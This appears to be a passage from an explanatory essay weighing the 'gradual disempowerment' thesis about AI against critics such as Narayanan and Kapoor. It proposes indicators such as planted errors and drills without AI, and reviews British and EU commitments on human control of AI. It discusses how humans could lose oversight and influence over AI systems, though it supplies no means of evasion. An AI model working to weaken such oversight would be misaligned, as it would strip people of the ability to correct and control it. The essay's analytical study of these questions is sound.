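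The examples of resistance fit both views. The Swing rioters helped bring about a reform that gave most of them nothing. Hollywood's screenwriters did better in 2023, when a strike of almost five months won them limits on how studios could use AI. But the studios still needed writers, and a strike by people nobody needs would put no pressure on their employers. Jedlička does not assume that resistance will succeed, and warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a danger only from the cases that survived it. The scenario might also unfold as predicted for years and then end in a sudden revolt.

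In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with the scenario's assumptions about speed and control. They distinguish between what AI models can do and what organisations do with them, and expect the second to change over decades. Factories took about that long to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that firms have good commercial reasons to keep AI under control, since an unreliable system is a bad product. They expect human work to consist increasingly of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it.

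The share of AI-led research at Anthropic rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, much faster than this view would suggest. But Anthropic builds AI, employs experts in it and has no old factory to redesign, so hospitals and courts may still take decades to adopt AI. If so, societies would have time to notice and correct problems. Slow change can be as thorough as fast change, though, and jobs checking AI's work would preserve human influence only if the people in them really checked it.

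### Readings that would favour each side

Both sides predict growing use of AI and rising GDP, so these trends would not settle their dispute. The readings in the next table would be more informative.

| Indicator | Favours gradual disempowerment | Favours the critics |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | Falls far below its past range and does not recover | Stays in range, or recovers as people find new work |
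| Planted errors | Human overseers miss more each year | Overseers keep catching most of them |
| Drills without AI | Recovery takes longer each year, or organisations stop holding drills | Recovery time holds steady |
| Strikes, protests and new laws | Governments and firms ignore or reverse them | They lead to lasting changes in how organisations use AI |
| Taxes on work | Their share falls, and policy follows public opinion less | Their share falls, but policy follows opinion as closely as before |
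| Differences between countries | Those that limit AI lose power or give up their limits | Several keep their limits and prosper |

A fall in the labour share would be stronger evidence if missed errors and failed drills also increased, because inequality between people could explain the fall but not easily the increases. The critics' case would be strongest if AI took over a lot of work and the other measures held steady. If AI spreads slowly, good results would not support their case, because the disempowerment claim would not yet have been tested.

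### What governments have promised to measure

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails for a proposed international agreement: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve the public good. The statement does not define control or name a test for it. According to the statement, the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, which begins on 14 December.

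On the same day, the government published the AI Security Institute's letter (2026) containing the figures on AI-led research. According to Faisal, the institute told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. Nobody yet knows, then, how to guarantee a pledge that humans will always keep control.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is more specific about what control involves. It requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be designed so that the people in charge can understand the system's limits, override its decisions and stop it. Those people must also be made aware of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too much. The Act does not set the share of errors they must catch, though planting errors would measure the share they do catch.

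Britain's first guardrail could become a measure in the same way, by recording how often people notice a planted fault and how long they take to stop the system. This would test control over one AI system at a time, so a society could pass every such test while its economy and government came to need people less. Burnham also said that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future. Checking whether they do would require different measures, such as how closely policy follows public opinion as taxes on work provide a smaller share of government revenue.
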